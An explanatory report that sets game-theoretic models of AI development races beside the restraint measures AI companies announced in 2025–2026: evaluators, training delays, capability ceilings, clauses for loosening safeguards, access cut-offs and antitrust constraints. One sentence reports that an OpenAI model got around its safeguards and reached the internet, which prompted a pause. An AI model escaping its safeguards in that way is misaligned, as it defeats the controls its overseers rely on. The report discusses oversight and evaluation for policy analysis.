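At a hazard of 0.15, both firms prefer the payoff of 5 from pacing to the 4 from racing, but they may still race because each expects the other to, as in the stag hunt.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cut-off falls from 0.1 to 0.04. Firms facing a hazard of 0.05 would then prefer pacing to racing, because pacing would be worth 7.14 and racing still only 6.67. But safety work that makes systems above the threshold less dangerous without raising the threshold makes pacing harder to sustain, because it raises the value of racing.

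### The leader gives up its lead

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. This doesn't add to the hazard, which depends only on the frontier. A leader at the threshold slows to the threshold's speed until the follower catches up, and then both firms continue at that speed.

A leader that is already above the threshold may pause at once or race a little further first, but if it is too far above, it races permanently. Tied firms face a similar limit, because existing systems remain above the threshold during a pause until safety catches up. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.15, tied firms would pause only if safety could catch up in less than about a year. An agreement to slow down can therefore come too late, even between firms that would have kept it earlier.

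A firm may lose little by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a slightly more capable firm expects 0.3448 times its current annual profit if it races at once. If it lets its rival catch up and the rival then keeps racing, it gets 0.3396. If the rival paces instead, the same formulas give 0.3699. Letting the rival catch up is therefore worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is at least 17 per cent likely to pace. A firm with a larger lead would have more to lose.

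### How hidden progress undermines pacing

A developer can train a powerful model months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the capability. A firm that breaks an agreement can then advance at full speed for L years before its rival responds, gaining a lead of L(1 − g). Both firms race at the same speed afterwards, so the rival never catches up.

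With the numbers above, the longest lag at which pacing can hold depends on the hazard as follows.

| Hazard per year | Value of joint racing (pacing is worth 5) | Longest lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 4.55 | 1.1 |
| 0.15 | 4.00 | 3.1 |
| 0.18 | 3.57 | 7.1 |
| 0.20 or more | 3.33 or less | No limit |

The years depend on invented rates, but the pattern is general. When pacing is only slightly better than racing, even a short period of secrecy makes cheating worthwhile. At 0.20 and above, each firm prefers to pace as long as the other does, even if a breach would not be punished with a race.

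Outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased models could shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms may benefit from committing to such disclosure. Their model assumes that a lead is permanent, whereas in Gan's model of the United States and China the follower learns from the leader, which would reduce the reward for cheating. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that systems cause no harm before deployment, so their model leaves out accidents inside a company.

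More transparency does not always help if stopping is permanent. In the model in *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival finds out after a random delay. If the delay is usually too long, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium. If it is usually shorter, each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, because the second to stop has the better technology.

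Trust also matters in that model, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At an intermediate level, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and speeding up detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, then easier as detection gets faster still. When trust is high, two rational firms become very unlikely to race forever.

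### People copy a rival's risks

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 online participants to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who got further won a prize. Unsafe choices also raised the winner's risk of a setback that wiped out its earnings, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

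The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, but they found no difference between maximums of 60 and 90 per cent. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The size of the prize may partly explain this. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move in nine is enough to win, and it carries a setback risk of only 10 per cent even when the maximum is 90.

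Players responded to each other. When a player was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although the evidence for this was weaker. Both patterns came from exploratory analysis, so they need to be tested on new data.

The experiment shows how risk-taking can spread, but it provides little evidence about whether people would slow down to avoid a shared disaster. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, and in each round both players earned more if both chose Unsafe than if both chose Safe.

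### Why a pledge fails in Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it finishes early. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

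Slowing down gives safety research more time. Gan calculates how much another month of delay reduces the total hazard and compares this with the reduction a lab would require to accept the delay. Under a common rule, all three labs would accept another month if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate r. Delay under this rule does not change any lab's chance of winning the prize.

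A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, and it fears losing the prize. For N labs, the reduction it demands is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, κ at 7.5 per cent a month and π at one half, the result is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percentage points a month, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

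| | Time to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common pace | Not the same for all labs | 57% |
| A binding rule slows all three | 69 months | 6% |

A voluntary pledge to keep the common pace fails because each lab would still gain by speeding up. Gan's inputs imply that a lab worth 1 unit without the prize has an expected payoff of about 1.6 units if all three labs keep the pledge. If one lab returns to racing speed while the others keep the pledge, it gets about 2.2. If all three race, each gets about 0.5.

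These payoffs have the same structure as those for the lorry permits, and a quick enough response could make breaking the pledge unprofitable. But each of Gan's labs chooses one research share for the whole race, so a lab that breaks the pledge never faces retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed as soon as they see a breach. This difference is the main reason the two models give different results, and Gan acknowledges that strategies that change over time could alter the result.

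The models also differ in how risk arises. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, risk depends only on the frontier, so a leader that slows to the threshold removes all of it. In Gan's model, each lab adds its own share of the risk, so one lab's restraint leaves most of it in place. If one lab slows to the common pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent.

Neither model settles whether several real companies could keep a pledge. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing result covers only two firms. With more, carrying out a threat to resume racing would also punish the companies that had kept the pledge. In the main version of Gan's model, each additional lab raises the hurdle, from 5.0 percentage points a month with two labs to 10.6 with four.

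Gan's figures also depend on assumptions about how dangerous and competitive the race is. The 75 per cent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that racing labs would use half their computing power for capability research. If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent risk instead, a common rule would reduce it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case. If the risk were below about 12 per cent, no value of κ would make labs race at the assumed speed.

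### Sharing discoveries or paying for safety

Gan finds that the labs would slow down without a rule on speed if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring the same danger closer for all of them, so each would choose the pace that is best for the three together. Publishing the findings would reveal much more than letting evaluators see how advanced a model is, because rivals would also learn how to build it. Delayed publication or private research would restore some of the reward for racing, and foreign competitors could also use the published findings.

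Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a paid intermediary instead. The proposal starts from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model in which firms race however large the potential catastrophe is. Let V be the value of a new AI system, I the cost of launching first, S the follower's share of the value, p the chance that the system is safe, and D the harm to each firm if it is not. The payoffs are

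Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected harm is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a firm decides whether to lead or follow. Leading is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p). If I is 10, S is 0.2 and p is 0.8, firms launch when V reaches about 21. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only once V reaches 47 if D is 100, or 328 if D is 1,000. When V is between 21 and the higher threshold, firms launch at an expected loss because each assumes that someone else will launch anyway.

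Under Kapelko's proposal, an intermediary would arrange for rival labs to share computing power, data and some research. Such deals could speed up AI development, so the intermediary would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from that acceleration and spend it on safety research. Joining would be voluntary. If a deal were worth $100 million in total and arranging it themselves would cost the labs $60 million, they would be better off paying the intermediary a $40 million fee.

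Once two labs know each other, they could make their next deal without paying the intermediary. To deter this, the intermediary would exclude labs that bypassed it. In this example, each lab would save 20 million by bypassing the intermediary once but lose 30 million on every future deal. With one deal per period, the threat of exclusion deters a lab whose discount factor is above 0.4.

The fee is harder to set than this suggests. If a deal increased the risk of a very large catastrophe, a fee equal to the expected harm could exceed the labs' gains from working together, and they would not join. The intermediary also needs safety research that does not make AI more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the research also speeds up capabilities, arranging more deals cannot fix the problem.

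Even research that improves only safety could lose some of its benefit. In Gan's model, labs usually race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

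## What have AI developers matched so far?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies keep to a common pace because each would notice a breach and could respond. Since 2025, real AI developers have promised to test, delay or limit their systems, but rivals can check few of these promises. Some developers have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a rival does. OpenAI and Anthropic have each moved to cut off a competitor's access to their models.

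### Four offers of restraint

| Offer | Who can check it | What follows a breach | Has a rival matched the costly part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models (2025) | Each company | The other can withdraw access | Yes, but it cost little |
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators (Sept 2026) | The evaluators, who publish reports | Bad publicity | OpenAI has, in part |
| Anthropic delays a training run (Nov 2026) | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators | Nothing specified | Not by early December |
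| OpenAI proposes limits tied to safeguards (Nov 2026) | Nobody named | Nothing specified | There is no limit to match yet |

The exchange of tests between OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to specific reciprocity. In the summer of 2025, each company tested the safety of models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI reported in August, in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more errors. Anthropic found that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse.

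If either company had withheld its models, the other could have done the same that day. But neither had to slow down, and the exchange did not cover unreleased models, where a company could build up a hidden lead. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists such cross-testing among several ways laboratories could work together, along with sharing incident reports and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. A pause would require a much larger sacrifice than the tests did.

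### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*).

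Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators would get offices, badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this a great idea and said his company would do it too. He first replied to the essay two and a half hours after it appeared, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also endorsed the essay that day, but only in general terms.

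The exchange began with an unconditional first step, as in Osgood's GRIT, but Anthropic and OpenAI then carried out the promise differently. Anthropic gave its fullest access to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. UA.News describes the terms in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI announced on 16 November that it would admit four organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

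| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six, for four months |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | OpenAI approves a list of staff, and must join in before substantive talks with anyone else |
| What the company may remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
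| Can the evaluators explain what is missing? | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI matched Anthropic in the number of evaluators but gave them less access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

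The evaluators' time and scope are also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR's first task at OpenAI covers one training run, though the largest of its kind. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

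Anthropic's programme has weaknesses too. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, before METR. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company under review.

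It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's response was reciprocity. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* came seven weeks after six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord promising independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking its programme to that accord, and notes that California sued the company the same week over its safety record. Altman's quick reply in September suggests Anthropic's example mattered, but the later pressure may explain why a programme followed.

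Companies may also copy one another to attract staff. Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer can spread a safety practice without threatening anyone, but only while the people it wants to hire care about the practice.

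Neither programme sets a penalty for withholding something from an evaluator. But evaluators can report that a company refused them access or removed evidence, so a rival would at least find out. It might find out late, since Apollo's team will spend four months inside OpenAI.

### A delay and a proposed ceiling

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a mechanism to slow or pause AI development worldwide. It said a pause would hold only if the other leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. This was a proposal for reciprocal restraint in the strict sense, but no pause followed.

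On 30 November Amodei announced a delay with no such condition. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if necessary. The company wanted time to make the model's behaviour safer and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

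Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller experiments. But it also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

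Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company released new models on 9 November, so it did not have to put off sales. However, in the prospectus for its stock market flotation, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. METR's researchers may also be able to see when the training starts. Rivals still have no agreed date to hold Anthropic to, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough.

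A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and letting developers raise the limits as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

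To place the thresholds, OpenAI would use *perplexity* along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Perplexity also depends on how a laboratory divides the text. If the first model's laboratory split every word into two pieces, and the model gave each correct piece a probability of 1/2, each whole word would still have a probability of 1/4, but the reported perplexity would be 2 instead of 4.

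OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. He also said that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A developer's systems could therefore become much more capable without their perplexity falling far enough to cross a threshold.

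OpenAI did make one concession when it published its own perplexity figures over time. Amodei welcomed this as progress toward a common measure, but Anthropic gives up nothing by praising it, while publishing its own figures would show rivals how well its research is going. The proposed ceiling doesn't bind anyone so far. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

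OpenAI also said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Business Standard reports that the pause followed an incident in which one of OpenAI's models got around safeguards and reached the internet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had already told reporters about an earlier pause after a security breach in July. Anthropic had also slowed some of its work by early September after its own incidents. These pauses resemble the case in which Eastland and Westland both cut permits after the same motorway accidents, because each company had its own reason to hold back and neither made its pause depend on the other's.

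Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. OpenAI's November statement supports his point, because in it the company complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

### Lowering safeguards to match a rival

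Developers have also planned for the opposite case, in which a rival is careless. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already contained a similar footnote.

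The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve little once a competitor sells a comparable system without them. Someone whom OpenAI refuses to help with a cyberattack can use the competitor's system instead. If OpenAI kept its safeguards, it would lose customers and might lose the means to do safety research on the most advanced models, while the public would be hardly any safer. The prospect of OpenAI relaxing its own safeguards in response also makes carelessness less profitable, since a careless company could not keep its advantage for long.

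But the response harms the public as well as the careless company, and it can lead both companies to loosen their safeguards repeatedly. Suppose a leading developer blocks 90 per cent of dangerous requests and its rival blocks 80 per cent. The leader is willing to be only 5 points stricter than the rival, while the rival wants to be 10 points looser to attract customers. The leader drops to 85, the rival to 75, the leader to 80 and the rival to 70. After ten rounds, the leader blocks 40 per cent and the rival 30.

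In each round, the leader could truthfully report that its adjustment made little difference, because users could already get the same help from a looser system. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might therefore not stop the repeated loosening unless the company compared the risk with its starting level. The promise to announce each adjustment would help more, because outsiders could add up the changes.

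Anthropic went further with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the third version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

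The new condition protects Anthropic from losing its position to a less careful company, but the promise also lapses when the race is close, which according to Amodei is nearly always. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, two firms that are level both slow down. Anthropic's delay in November shows that it may still hold back without a promise, but a rival can rely on a published rule more than on a voluntary choice.

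In its 2018 charter, OpenAI took the opposite approach to a successful rival. It was concerned about a competitive race without time for safety, and said it would stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It suggested that a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

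OpenAI would have to give Anthropic this help only if it agreed that Anthropic was close to succeeding, ahead of OpenAI itself, and safe enough to assist. Anthropic might seem a candidate because Amodei wrote in June 2026 that very powerful AI could arrive in one to two years. But a rival cannot invoke the promise, since OpenAI makes all three judgements.

### Cutting off a competitor's access

Developers also sell one another access to their models and can withhold it. In June 2025, with a few days' notice, Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a company that makes programming tools. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through. Windsurf offered the latest Claude models again after another company, Cognition, bought it in July.

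In early August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools, but said it would still allow access for safety tests and comparisons. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not restrict Anthropic in return, and the two companies published their tests of each other's models later that month.

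OpenAI may have chosen not to cut Anthropic's access in return because doing so would have cost it sales without restoring its own access to Claude. Both companies were also learning from the safety tests, which gave them a reason to keep the tests separate from the dispute. Anthropic's exemption for safety tests made this easier.

A year later, after Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, another maker of programming tools, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the date in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026). SpaceX also owns a rival AI developer, SpaceXAI.

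Two of these cut-offs responded to an actual or expected change of owner, and one to an alleged breach of contract. None responded to an earlier restriction by the other side, so none was retaliatory in the strict sense. They still hurt programmers who had chosen Windsurf or Cursor and had no part in the dispute, much as the American truck duty hurt countries that had never restricted chicken imports.

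Anthropic's standard terms forbid customers to use its services to build competing products or train competing models, and OpenAI's forbid them to use its models' output to develop competing models. These rules are similar but not reciprocal, because each company would probably keep its own even if the other dropped its rule, to stop rivals from copying its work.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to pause

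Competition law makes a mutual pause riskier than a pause by one company. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. Felstead discusses this problem for AI laboratories, along with the risks of dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information.

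Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that engineers could not justify a ban on competitive bidding among themselves by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. The engineers had argued that low prices would lead to dangerous work. Officials also have reason to distrust companies that agree to go slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces air pollution, and the case was settled.

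A company may legally delay its own training run, and a rival that sees the delay may choose to do the same without any agreement. The antitrust risk comes mainly from the conditional promise that makes restraint reciprocal, as when one company says "we will stop if you do" and the other accepts. Even an offer that the rival rejects can create legal risk, since the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies for inviting competitors to collude.

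A pause for safety might still survive in court, particularly if it were short, limited to a specific danger and open to outside inspection. But Felstead points out that companies may avoid useful cooperation merely because they fear an investigation. In 2024, Anthropic asked the government for guidance on what competitors could do together. That year, the competition authorities also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. Felstead proposes new guidance and changes to the law that would protect some kinds of safety cooperation.

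Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. That is true of admitting evaluators, which each company can do on its own. An agreement among companies on how fast they may all train their models is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. But companies may jointly ask Congress to impose a limit, because American courts generally protect efforts to influence legislation from antitrust law.

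### Whom would a common limit protect?

David Sacks, a technology investor who used to advise the White House on AI, has long distrusted AI companies' motives. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it used fear of AI to get rules that would protect it from competitors. When Amodei and Altman called for slower progress in September 2026, Sacks dared them to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, that would show their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

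Anthropic can reply that the rules it wants would apply to itself and spare small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI says that common standards should allow different technical approaches and leave room for many companies to succeed.

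These thresholds protect start-ups, but the rules could still favour larger companies. Suppose compliance costs every covered company $100 million a year. That is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that has just reached $500 million. Limits on new training could also keep the leading companies in their current order, and the largest may not object to that.

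The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites in defence of the companies, argues that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, while the argument over AI is public. But some of that argument takes place in private. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised revisions covering whether federal rules would override state laws. In his November essay, Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies from lawsuits.

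Anthropic's delay partly met Sacks's challenge, though sceptics can say the company gave up little. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

### Why Amodei asks for a law

Amodei would accept a longer wait before using new models for AI development if his rivals had to wait too. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to consider requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If a company trained such a model every 120 days, it would be unable to use its newest model for this work about 12 per cent of the time under Anthropic's rule, and 50 to 75 per cent of the time under such a law.

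He also wants companies to assess a model's risks before training it as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed evaluators would test models, and a regulator could block dangerous ones. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

A law would also change the response to a breach. If a company breaks a voluntary pause, its rivals can respond only by racing again. A regulator can fine the offender or block its model while the other companies keep holding back. It can also demand to see unreleased models, whereas a rival that saw them could learn how to build a competing product.

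Its power would depend on what evaluators could measure and what penalties Congress allowed. Mowshowitz suspects that a determined company could easily game required risk reports. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), goes much further and proposes banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control, whereas Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Congress may also be slow to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

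An American law would not bind Chinese developers. In September Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In November he estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Three waits of 60 to 90 days total six to nine months. They would delay progress by less than that, because companies could keep using older models, but over a few years they could use up much of the lead. Amodei therefore also supports three bills to hold China back, so his plan for restraint among American companies depends partly on new restrictions against a rival state.
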